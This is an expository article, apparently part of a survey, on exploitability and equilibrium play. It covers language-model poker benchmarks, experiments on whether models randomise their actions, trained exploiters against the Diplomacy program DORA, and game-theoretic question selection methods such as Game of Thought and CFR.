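A policy can therefore go wrong in two ways. A value error is an action that loses something even against an equilibrium opponent. A frequency error is an action that belongs to the equilibrium but which the player takes too often or too rarely. It costs nothing until an opponent notices. Four policies for the second player show the difference:

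| Second player's policy | Equilibrium first player earns | Best-responding first player earns | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | −1/18 | −1/18 | 0 |
| Never bluffs with the Jack | −1/18 | +1/18 | 1/9 |
| Bets and calls only with the King | −1/18 | +1/6 | 2/9 |
| Always bets the Queen after a check | +1/9 | +1/9 | 1/6 |

Betting the Queen is a value error, because Jacks fold and Kings call, but the rest of that policy follows the equilibrium. The full loss from this error appears in a match against the equilibrium player who checks every card. The policy that bets and calls only with the King makes no value errors, so the same match can't distinguish it from perfect play, even though it is the most exploitable of the four policies. This is because an equilibrium opponent never changes its mixture of actions, and that mixture makes the actions in question equally good.

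### Language models at the poker table

Most poker tests of language models are matches of this kind. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tested each model over 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program that approximates an equilibrium (GTO stands for "game-theory optimal", poker players' term for equilibrium play). The benchmark uses a statistical method that removes much of the luck, so it needs only a tenth as many hands for the same precision. Results are in big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per hundred hands, a measure on which strong professionals win about 5.

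Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, later tested newer models against the same program and also gave some models rules written by expert players:

| Player | Model alone | With expert rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Extra High reasoning | −13.2 | −5.7 |
| GPT-5.3, Extra High reasoning | −16.0 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 | −8.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | −8.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | – |
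| GPT-4o | −64.9 | – |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | – |
| Always fold | −64.6 | – |
| Expert rules, no language model | – | −13.2 |

Value errors have become smaller. A player who folds every hand loses only the forced bets, an average of 75 big blinds per hundred hands, and GPT-4 lost much more than that. Some of the remaining errors are basic. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, for example by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit.

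Provost and colleagues also found signs of naive selection. The models mixed raising, calling and folding with their starting hands much less than the equilibrium program did. When an opponent raised first, GPT-5.3 reraised with only its very best hands and called with nearly everything else. A reraise therefore revealed a very strong hand, much like a bet from a Kuhn player who never bluffs. They conclude that the models are probably highly exploitable, but they couldn't measure by how much, because GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents and the scores therefore reflect only value errors.

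All four researchers work for GTO Wizard, a company that sells poker study tools built around this program. They have a commercial interest in presenting it as the standard for good play, and outsiders can't inspect it. But the program has a good record, having beaten Slumbot, the winner of the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands.

In PokerSkill, an ordinary program labels the type of hand, the shared cards and the betting so far for the model, looks up the advice that applies, and narrows the choice to a few sensible actions. The model then picks one. A version without the model, which always took the first action the rules permitted, did as well as GPT-5.5 alone, and combining GPT-5.5 with the rules did better than either. The combined agents also lost less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot did. Li and colleagues conclude from this that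 their agents outperform Slumbot, but the agents never played Slumbot, and losing less to a common opponent doesn't show which would win.

The lower losses also don't show that the agents became harder to exploit. The rules include some equilibrium frequencies for the opening round, but we can't tell from the match whether the model followed them. Li and colleagues have published the rules, so an opponent could study them. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were recent models at the time of the test in spring 2026, but stronger ones have come out since.

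It is hard to tell how often a model mixes its actions by watching it play. *Poker Arena* (2026) gives models a mixing score, which is one minus the share of the most common action in similar situations. Equilibrium play typically scores between 0.35 and 0.55, and a score below 0.30 suggests almost no variation. But the test groups situations by betting round and position and ignores the player's cards, so the score mostly reflects how often those cards change. In Kuhn poker, if the first player always checks, a second player who bets only with a King will bet a third of the time and score 0.33 without ever randomising. An equilibrium player would score 0.44.

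### Knowing the probabilities and acting on them

To mix correctly, a player has to work out the right probabilities and then act on them. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested these steps separately. The first test was a simple game with the following prizes, in multiples of a base amount, with the row player's prize first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
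| **Bottom** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

At equilibrium, the row player chooses Top half the time for any k, because the column player then gets 1.5 from either column. The column player chooses Left with probability 1/k. A larger k should therefore change only the column player's behaviour, but a naive row player will be drawn to the larger payoff.

Foster tested GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three open models, all with reasoning. At k = 8, every model chose Top in at least 95% of its replies as the row player. In an earlier experiment, 96% of people chose Top. A column player who always chose Right would earn at least 1.95 against any of these models, 30% more than at equilibrium.

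At k = 2, the models nearly always chose the action listed first, and Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 of its row replies. Foster had listed each action first in half the prompts, so each model chose Top about half the time and appeared to mix.

The models often worked out the equilibrium mixture and then argued for a single action. Foster read a sample of 68 replies from the games with larger prizes and found this pattern in all the replies from Gemma and Qwen3.8, and in all of Haiku's in the column role. In one reply, Gemma wrote that it would be flipping a coin at equilibrium, added "But since I have to pick one", and chose Top.

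In the second test, Foster gave the models the probabilities and asked them only to choose actions with those probabilities. When the probabilities were unequal, Haiku and Gemini chose the more likely action every time, and Luna did in all but 6 of 960 replies. Reasoning doubled Qwen's average error from 9 to 18 percentage points. A language model samples its tokens at random, but a long chain of reasoning seems to settle the choice before the model starts its answer.

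Showing the models their past choices brought their totals closer to the requested split, but their play still wasn't random. Asked to split ten choices evenly, Gemma produced exactly five of each in all 48 sequences, while coin flips would do so in about 12. Five of the six models switched actions 80% to 99% of the time, so an opponent who saw the last choice could usually guess the next.

Giving the models a random number generator largely solved the second problem, reducing every model's average error to 3 points or less. But in the game itself, the models could choose whether to use it. Haiku did almost every time, while Gemma used it in only 7% of decisions at k = 4 and k = 8. Foster then used half of each model's replies to pick the opponent's best action and the other half to measure what that action earned. Even with the generator available, the opponent earned 4% to 14% more than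 its equilibrium payoff against four of the models, but had no detectable advantage over Haiku or Luna. Haiku and Flash are the lighter models in their families, so larger ones may behave differently.

Wang and colleagues tried to improve the first step in poker. They turned more than 250 million decisions by a commercial solver into short rules, then asked language models to predict the solver's frequencies for hands they hadn't seen. The rules cut the average distance from the solver's frequencies from 0.211 to 0.100 across eight model set-ups. These distances are for the frequencies a model writes down, and Foster's results suggest that the same model may not follow them when it has to act.

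### Beliefs and actions in smaller models

Even a naive player responds to its cards, but smaller models don't always do that. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) scored every decision made by three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters in five small games: Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Liar's Dice, the bidding game Goofspiel and a version of Hex with hidden moves. The models faced four kinds of opponent and made about 1.2 million decisions with no memory of earlier hands.

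In 38 combinations of model, game and opponent, the model saw different situations and the equilibrium policy responded to them. When the model had the same options, its action never changed with the situation in 10 of these combinations, always changed in 8, and sometimes changed in the other 20. Ignoring the situation is a different failure from not bluffing. A player who plays a King exactly like a Jack reveals nothing about their hand, but loses the advantage of holding the better card.

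Kingston and colleagues also asked each model, in a separate call, to estimate the probability of each hidden card or position the opponent might have. Against an equilibrium opponent, the models put an average of 25% to 29% of the probability in the wrong place, which is worse than a player who never updated its initial beliefs. They then checked whether each model's action was a best response to its own stated belief. A random action would be a best response about 37% of the time. Qwen2.5-14B beat chance by 18 percentage points and Mistral-Nemo by 8, while OLMo-2-13B did no better than chance.

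These gaps don't prove that the models ignored their beliefs, because the two prompts may have led them to assume different opponents. The question about beliefs specified an unexploitable opponent, while the request for an action didn't describe the opponent.

The results for fixed actions also depend heavily on the set-up. Kingston and colleagues used a temperature of 0, so the models always chose their most likely token. At a temperature of 0.2, the number of cells with a fixed action fell from 16 to 5, out of the 46 in which the model saw different situations. This count includes 8 cells where the equilibrium policy doesn't vary either. Under an earlier version of the prompt, Mistral gave the same response to every card in Kuhn poker and OLMo mostly didn't. Under the final version, the reverse was true. The findings on beliefs barely changed with temperature.

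Kingston and colleagues tested three models, none of them reasoning models, and don't claim that their results apply to language models in general. The fixed actions probably don't carry over to the strongest models, since GPT-5.3 clearly raises some hands and folds others. Foster's newer models also don't mix their actions, and reasoning didn't fix this. We don't yet know whether larger models act on their stated beliefs, and Kingston and colleagues are now testing models with around 30 billion parameters.

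### Estimating the worst case

Full poker is too large for an exact best response, so researchers settle for a lower bound. One method, called local best response, uses some knowledge of poker:

1. Use the tested player's policy to work out how likely each of its possible hands is, given its actions so far.
2. Estimate the value of a few options, such as folding, calling, betting the size of the pot or betting everything, by assuming that both players will only check or call afterwards.
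3. Take the option with the highest estimate, and repeat at the next decision.

*Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) describes a version that only checks and calls in the first two betting rounds. It starts choosing its actions in the last two rounds, after the tested player has had more chances to make mistakes.

The alternative is to train an exploiter, as Timbers and colleagues did, but neither method is always better. Against the hold'em player who only calls, their exploiter fell well short of the maximum, while local best response came within 0.02 big blinds of it because the method assumes that the opponent will just call. Against a player who chooses at random, the trained exploiter won 8.71 of a possible 8.80 big blinds, added up over both seats, and local best response won 5.69. An evaluator can run both methods and keep the larger figure.

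Local best response would be expensive to run against a language model. After all five shared cards are on the table, the exploiter can't see 45 of the 52 cards, so its opponent could have any of 990 two-card hands. The first step requires knowing what the model would have done with each one. The evaluator can't read a reasoning model's probabilities off its last token, and would have to ask about each hand several times. Provost and colleagues paid about 38 cents for each hand GPT-5.4 played.

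A trained exploiter needs only to play against the model, though it may need a great many games. The amount of training it needs also indicates how hard the model is to learn to beat. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, since a perfect opponent beats both every time, but the strong program is much harder to learn to beat.

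Exploiting an opponent can also make a player easier to exploit. In Kuhn poker, the first player takes advantage of the missing bluff by betting every King and folding every other card to a bet. If the second player notices, it can bet after every check and fold to every bet. The first player then loses an average of 1/3 chip per hand. Its exploitability is 5/18, more than twice that of the policy it was exploiting.

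*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) computes the exact exploitability of search programs written by a language model in tests on three small games. Adding a component that inferred the opponent's hidden cards from its actions raised exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc poker and from 0.47 to 0.57 in Liar's Dice. An opponent who knows how a program interprets its actions can choose actions that mislead the program.

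### A strong player that an exploiter can beat

A policy that plays well against capable opponents isn't necessarily robust. The clearest example is DORA, a program for the board game Diplomacy that was trained by self-play and described in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021). Diplomacy players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time, so predictable orders are dangerous. DORA isn't a language model, and it doesn't pick its orders naively. On each turn it computes an approximate equilibrium over a set of promising orders and samples from the resulting mixture.

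In a two-player version of the game, DORA averaged 78% of the points over 26 games against top human players, after an adjustment for luck. The players had been free to practise against it as much as they liked. Bakhtin and colleagues then froze DORA and trained exploiters against it:

| Exploiter | Win rate against DORA |
|---|---|
| Starts from DORA's networks and learns new position values and new orders | 90.5% |
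| Standard reinforcement learning | 77.0% |
| Starts from DORA's networks and learns only new position values | 65.7% |

DORA would have looked fairly robust if it had been tested against only the weakest exploiter. Letting DORA search for additional orders during play reduced the best exploiter's win rate to 85.8%, so some of DORA's weakness came from overlooking good orders.

Bakhtin and colleagues explain that the exploiter has the easier task because it only needs a good reply to one fixed policy, while DORA has to balance its probabilities against every possible reply. *Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar result in another two-player game. For every method tested, trained exploiters eventually beat the best policy more than half the time.

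Neither Provost and colleagues nor Li, Wang and Huang trained an exploiter against a language model, so their scores don't give an upper limit on what one could win. Foster also notes that people who delegate decisions to the same model may share its tendencies, so an opponent who learns to beat one user's agent could profit from the others.

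## How does game-solving search make a model's questions robust?

A language model can propose a few actions and leave a program to calculate each one's probability and draw one at random. Best-of-Nash does this for possible answers to a prompt, and the same kind of calculation can select which question to ask. Researchers study question selection with the game Twenty Questions, in which one player thinks of an item and the other tries to identify it with up to twenty yes-or-no questions. Medical diagnosis and fault-finding have a similar structure, where the items are diseases or faults and the questions are about symptoms.

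### Looking ahead for information

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty of Thoughts*, combined a language model with a search for informative questions. Their method, UoT, works in four steps:

1. The model proposes several questions, given the conversation so far and the items that are still possible.
2. For each question, the model sorts the remaining items into those with the answer "yes" and those with the answer "no".
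3. It repeats both steps for each possible answer, up to three questions ahead, which produces a tree of possible conversations.
4. A program scores every question in the tree by its information gain and asks the one with the highest expected total.

Information gain is the expected fall in uncertainty about the item. If the probability of a "yes" is p, then

gain = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

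A question that splits the probability in half gains one bit, while one that splits it into a quarter and three quarters gains 0.81. (UoT's reward lowers the scores of uneven splits a little further.)

With GPT-4 and a known list of items, UoT raised the success rate from 50.5% to 71.2% on common objects and from 43.7% to 67.3% on troubleshooting. Across five models and five datasets, it raised success rates by an average of 38.1% over direct prompting, where the model simply asks its next question.

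Computing p requires the probability of each item. The method allows any probabilities, but Hu and colleagues had no good estimates and treated all items as equally likely. If that is wrong, the search may use fewer questions to identify rare diseases but more to identify a common one. A patient whose disease takes longest to isolate is also badly served every time, because the search always picks the highest-scoring question.

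### An adversary picks the item

*Game of Thought* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) has an opponent choose the item instead of assuming that every item is equally likely. In its game, Strategic Language Search, this item chooser secretly picks from a list that both players know, and can't lie or switch items afterward. The questioner asks yes-or-no questions until only one item fits the answers. For each question, the questioner loses one point and the item chooser gains one, so the game is zero-sum. All the items that fit the same questions and answers belong to one information set.

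At equilibrium, the questioner's policy minimises the expected number of questions for whichever item takes longest. Cui and colleagues illustrate this with three items and three questions:

| | Related to codes? | Is it a movie? | Is it a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Oppenheimer** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Alan Turing** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **A Beautiful Mind** | Yes | Yes | No |

A "no" identifies the item immediately. A "yes" leaves two items, and one more question separates them. If the questioner always asks about codes first, Oppenheimer takes one question and the other items take two, so the worst case is 2. If the questioner picks the first question at random, every item has a one-in-three chance of being identified immediately:

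expected cost = 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 = 5/3

The item chooser can hold the questioner to this cost by picking each item equally often, so 5/3 is the value of the game.

A search that treats the items as equally likely gives all three questions the same score, so it might always ask about codes first. Suppose 80% of people think of Alan Turing and 10% think of each of the others. Asking about codes first then takes 1.9 questions on average, compared with 1.67 for the random questioner. A questioner who knew that most people think of Turing would ask about movies first and need only 1.2.

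In the weighted version, some items matter more, as when one disease is more urgent than another. The cost is the number of questions multiplied by the item's weight. Give Oppenheimer a weight of 3 and the others a weight of 2. If the questioner starts with the question that singles out a given item with probability p, that item costs its weight times (2 − p). A uniform first question therefore costs 3 × 5/3 = 5 for Oppenheimer and 10/3 for the others. The questioner can lower the maximum by making all three costs equal:

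3(2 − p₁) = 2(2 − p₂) = 2(2 − p₃), with p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = 1

The solution is (3/4, 1/8, 1/8), which gives every item a cost of 15/4. Oppenheimer has the highest weight, but at equilibrium the item chooser picks it only a quarter of the time because the questioner usually checks for it first.

### Hard problems and even splits

Suppose the questioner already knows that the item is Oppenheimer and wants to prove it with at most k questions from a long list. Each question rules out some of the other items, and together the chosen questions must rule out all the others. This is the set cover problem in another form, and Cui and colleagues prove that deciding whether k questions are enough is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves all such problems in polynomial time, so even a best response to an item chooser who always picks the same item can be hard to compute.

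The problem becomes easy if the questioner can ask any yes-or-no question, including "Is it item 1 or item 3?". With 2^k items, the questioner can halve the list each time and finish in exactly k questions, and no policy has a better worst case. The item chooser's equilibrium policy is to pick uniformly, so UoT's assumption of equal probabilities does no harm here. This result depends on the list halving exactly each time. With three items, every useful first question separates one item from the other two, so the questioner still has to randomise to lower the worst-case expected number of questions from 2 to 5/3.

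Real questions rarely split a list of diseases in half. A game-solving program can handle uneven splits in time that grows polynomially with the size of the game tree, but the tree is slow to build. For 25 breeds of cat and dog, the tree had 3,763 information sets and took five to six hours to build, because a language model had to propose and answer the questions at each one.

### The algorithm

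Game of Thought, or GoT, therefore builds only the part of the tree just ahead, as poker programs do:

1. The language model proposes three questions and sorts the remaining items by their answers to each.
2. It repeats this for every outcome until the tree is three questions deep. The tree can then have 43 information sets where the questioner must choose and 216 endpoints.
3. The program estimates the total cost at each endpoint as the number of questions asked in the tree plus log₂ of the number of items left.
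4. It solves this small game to find the probability of asking each question.
5. It draws the next question from those probabilities, asks it, removes the items that don't fit the answer, and starts again.

An endpoint with eight items left adds log₂ 8 = 3 questions to the estimate. This is optimistic because three questions are enough only if each one splits the remaining items evenly. In the weighted game, the program multiplies the estimated total by the largest weight among the remaining items.

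Because the program makes the random draw, the language model can't settle on a single action, as the models in Foster's experiments did.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

The program solves each small game by counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007. The two players play the game against each other repeatedly. After each round, every player works out, for each action a at each information set I,

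regret(I, a) = P(I) × [value of a at I − value of the current policy at I]

P(I) is the probability that the other player's choices and chance lead to I, assuming that the player tries to get there. The regret is "counterfactual" because it includes situations that the player's own policy would avoid. The player adds up each action's regrets over all rounds so far. In the next round, it chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals, or uniformly if no total is positive.

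In the weighted three-item game, both players start with uniform policies. Against a uniform item chooser, the questioner's expected loss is 11/3 if it asks about codes first and 4 if it starts with either of the other questions. The average is 35/9, so the questioner's regret is 2/9 for the codes question and −1/9 for each of the others. In the second round, the questioner always asks about codes first, and the item chooser always picks Oppenheimer, which scored highest for it in the first round. But Oppenheimer now scores only 3, while either of the other items would score 4, so in the third round the item chooser picks Oppenheimer 5/9 of the time and each of the others 2/9 of the time. The policies keep shifting, but the questioner's average policy approaches asking about codes first 3/4 of the time and starting with each of the other questions 1/8 of the time.

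As in self-play with mirror descent, only the average policy converges in most variants of CFR (*Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, 2019). *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) gives the same guaranteed rate, 1/√T over T rounds. A variant called CFR+, which resets negative totals to zero, has reached a rate of about 1/T in practice, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Storing the average is easy here because the policy is a short table of probabilities.

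### Why solving again midway is safe

Each time GoT solves a new small game, it lets the item chooser pick again from all the items that still fit. This seems to give the chooser too much freedom, because the real item can't change during the conversation. GoT could instead treat the chooser's probabilities from the first solution as fixed.

Suppose that after several questions only Oppenheimer, Alan Turing and A Beautiful Mind are left, with equal odds. If the odds are fixed, all three possible next questions are equally good, and the program may always ask about codes. An item chooser who expects this can pick Alan Turing from the beginning and always force the questioner to ask two more questions. If the item chooser can pick again at this point, the program has to protect against all three items, so it chooses among the questions at random and keeps the expected number of further questions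 to 5/3 for each item.

Poker researchers call this max-margin re-solving. In general, the program must compare each of the opponent's starting points with an earlier estimate of its value, and improve on the estimates as evenly as possible. GoT can skip the comparison because its estimate depends only on which items are left, so it is the same for every starting point. Cui and colleagues prove that GoT is safe relative to such estimates. But the proof doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, and an optimistic log₂ value can still lead the program towards a set of items that is hard to separate.

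### Worst-case results

Cui and colleagues ran every method against every item in each dataset and recorded the item that took the most questions. GoT and UoT chose from the same candidate questions wherever possible, and both looked three questions ahead. Lower numbers are better:

| Items | GPT-4.1: GoT | GPT-4.1: UoT | GPT-4.1: direct prompting | Qwen2.5-72B: GoT | Qwen2.5-72B: UoT | Qwen2.5-72B: direct prompting |
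|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 136 common items | 10.2 | 11 | 13.8 | 10.0 | 11 | 12.7 |
| 128 animals, dishes, scientists and weapons | 11.8 | 13 | 16.2 | 10.8 | 12 | 19.2 |
| 25 cat and dog breeds | 7.4 | 9 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 8 | 8.0 |
| 100 diseases | 12.2 | 13 | 16.8 | 10.5 | 12 | 12.4 |
| 59 car faults | 7.9 | 9 | 12.7 | 7.5 | 9 | 10.7 |

GoT always did best, but its lead over UoT was only 0.8 to 1.6 questions. Because GoT's questions vary, its score for each item is a mean over ten plays, and "worst case" here means the item with the highest mean. A single game could last longer than the figure in the table, and randomising can't make the longest possible game shorter than it is under the best fixed policy. Cui and colleagues don't report that maximum, which would matter to a doctor who can order at most ten tests.

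It is also unclear how much of GoT's lead over UoT comes from randomising, because UoT differs in using a fixed policy and in aiming for information instead of a good worst case. In one test on the 25 breeds, Cui and colleagues built the complete tree with GPT-4.1's questions. GoT's worst case was 5.64 questions and UoT's was 8. A fixed policy's worst case is a whole number and can't beat the equilibrium, so if 5.64 is close to the equilibrium value, the best fixed policy would need at least 6 questions. That policy might have closed most of the gap, but the study didn't include a fixed policy chosen for its worst case.

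In the weighted tests, GPT-5.2 rated the severity of each disease and car fault from 1 to 10, while the weights for objects and breeds were random. The table gives the highest value of weight times questions:

| Items | GPT-4.1: GoT | GPT-4.1: UoT | GPT-4.1: direct prompting | Qwen2.5-72B: GoT | Qwen2.5-72B: UoT | Qwen2.5-72B: direct prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common items | 152.1 | 227.4 | 224.0 | 151.9 | 228.5 | 235.7 |
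| Breeds | 23.2 | 32.1 | 36.9 | 32.3 | 47.0 | 47.8 |
| Diseases | 78.3 | 110.0 | 116.0 | 73.6 | 99.0 | 114.3 |
| Car faults | 61.4 | 81.0 | 90.1 | 62.3 | 74.0 | 80.0 |

GoT's worst cost was 16% to 34% lower than UoT's. Part of this advantage comes from accounting for the weights when scoring questions. Every method's prompt for proposing questions included the weights, but UoT's scoring rule ignored them, and the study didn't test a version of UoT that gave heavier items more importance. The advantage also depends on how the weights are distributed. When Cui and colleagues drew them from a uniform distribution, it was about as small as in the unweighted game.

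### The cost on average

Cui and colleagues tested whether protecting the worst-off item makes most conversations longer. They ran Qwen2.5-72B on the 100 diseases, using 50 sets of disease frequencies based on how often each disease occurred in the data. GoT and UoT took about the same number of questions on average, and both did better than direct prompting.

They then used frequencies weighted towards a single disease. When this was the disease that took UoT longest, UoT's average rose much more than GoT's, but the two averages stayed close when it was the disease that took GoT longest. An unfavourable mix of patients could therefore raise UoT's average more than GoT's, at least in this dataset.

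### Errors, missing items and weak questions

These results assume that every answer is correct. During planning, the language model sorts the items by their answers, and in the experiments Cui and colleagues reused this sorting to answer the questions, so the two could never disagree. In UoT's original set-up, a separate model answered. When Cui and colleagues tried to reproduce those results, the planning model often sorted the true item wrongly and eliminated it, which forced a restart and greatly lengthened the worst cases. If each answer had an independent 5% chance of eliminating the true item, 46% of twelve-question conversations would lose it. Tolerating errors may matter more than the one question that GoT saves.

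Yes-or-no answers also rule out too many possibilities. As Hu and colleagues point out, a patient without a fever may still have COVID-19. The game stops when one item is left, so a patient whose disease isn't on the list can get a wrong diagnosis with no sign of doubt. The medical test used 100 of the 461 diseases in its source dataset.

The quality of the equilibrium depends on which questions the language model proposes. In the three-item game, if the model doesn't propose "Is it a person?" as a first question, the item chooser can always pick A Beautiful Mind and raise the cost back to 2. Cui and colleagues found the same problem in a test where one breed had a weight of 100 and the rest had a weight of 1. The best first question was whether the item was the breed with the weight of 100. GoT asked this question when the researchers added it to the list, but did much worse when they didn't.

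Improving the questions a model proposes can help more than improving how it selects among them. With GPT-4.1, UoT's worst case on the 128 mixed items was 10 when the prompt demanded even splits, compared with 11.8 for GoT with the ordinary prompt. But the even-split prompt also produced some questions about the item's name, such as whether it starts with a letter from A to M, which a patient who doesn't know the name of their disease couldn't answer.

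### When nobody is trying to hide the item

A clinic that knows how common each disease is can usually ask fewer questions by using those rates, as in the example where most people think of Alan Turing. Although no adversary really chooses a patient's disease, planning as if one did can protect patients when the rates are unknown or some delays are especially harmful.

*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) restricts its adversary to distributions within a limited KL divergence, because an unrestricted adversary could make an experiment's results unrelated to what the experimenter wants to learn. GoT's adversary can't lie, so it can't make answers uninformative, but it can put all the probability on one rare disease. A similar limit could keep its distribution close to known disease rates.

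*Learning Against Nature* (2026) favours minimax regret, which compares a decision with the best one available to someone who knew the true process. In the weighted three-item game, even a fully informed questioner needs one question to confirm the item, so only the questions after the first count towards regret. An item's regret is then its weight times (1 − p), and the policy that equalises regrets starts with the codes question half the time instead of three quarters. The heavier item still gets priority, but less than before, because its unavoidable first question no longer counts.

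### Questions with uncertain answers

Bayesian experimental design starts from a belief about the unknown item and picks the question expected to reduce uncertainty most. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, apply it without assuming that each item has a definite answer to each question:

expected information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer once the item is known

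In their illustration, the players are trying to identify a famous man. Asking whether he is European scores 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80, while asking whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal scores 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01. People would disagree about his taste in metal mostly because they wouldn't know it, even if they were told who he was. A method that scored questions only by how evenly they split the answers would rate the two almost equally.

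BED-LLM doesn't need a fixed list either. The language model suggests possible items, a filter removes those that make the earlier answers too unlikely, and the program treats the rest as equally probable. With GPT-4o, the final success rates were:

| Items | Direct prompting | Most even split | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 45% | 83% | 93% |
| Celebrities | 45% | 63% | 86% |
| Things | 34% | 40% | 64% |

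Without the filter on the language model's own suggestions, success on animals fell to 25%. BED-LLM also kept its advantage when a different model gave the answers, a test that isn't possible with GoT's reused answers. *CA-BED* (Arnould, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) adds a look-ahead over several turns and reports success rates 21.8% higher on average than with direct prompting.

These methods relax two of GoT's strictest assumptions, but they optimise the average under the model's beliefs, so they don't guarantee good performance on items to which the model gives little or no probability. For example, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, trained a small reasoning model to ask informative questions about animals, but in one run the training list contained only mammals. "Is it a mammal?" earned almost no reward, since the answer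 was always yes. After this training, the model did worse on other animals than it had before.

With a broader list, the trained model solved more games than BED-LLM in most categories. It also took 39 seconds per game, compared with 2,376 for BED-LLM, because it didn't have to search at every turn. A version trained on guessing diseases asked the questions in a simulated clinic, where another model made the diagnosis. Accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.7% in dermatology and from 84.8% to 90.2% in other specialties, gains of only four cases out of 95 and five out of 92. The training reward was still an average over the list, with no adversary.

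### Steering a dialogue

A solver can also choose how a model speaks. In *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024) treat a conversation as a game in which each action is an instruction to the model, such as "use an assertive tone". The model writes the message, another model scores the outcome for each player, and CFR computes how often to give each instruction. They tested this on 200 generated games each of meeting scheduling, fruit trading and debate.

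In the debates, where outcomes scored 0 or 1, a player gained 0.106 on average by following the solver against an unguided opponent. When both players followed it, a player who switched to another strategy gained only 0.024. In the meeting and fruit games, the gain from following the solver was just under 0.04, and the gain from switching away from it was about 0.01. So when both players followed the solver, neither could gain much by switching strategies within the game it was given.

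That game leaves out most of what an opponent might say, since a real negotiator isn't limited to four tones and could make an offer that none of the listed instructions would produce. Gemp and colleagues partly address this by generating new instructions and keeping those that do best against the current equilibrium. This added "angry", "relaxed" and "enthusiastic" to the fruit game, but it still tries only a few more options. The model may also not follow an instruction. In the debates, a classifier recognised the requested style in only 75 of 100 messages.

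The guarantees are also weaker than in Twenty Questions. Both traders can gain from an exchange of fruit, so the game is general-sum, and CFR's average play approaches only a coarse correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player gains by ignoring the joint plan and committing to one fixed strategy in advance. The equilibrium doesn't ensure a minimum payoff against a stranger who follows a different plan. A language model also assigned the payoffs, so the solver may find a tone that scores well with that model without getting a better deal from a person.
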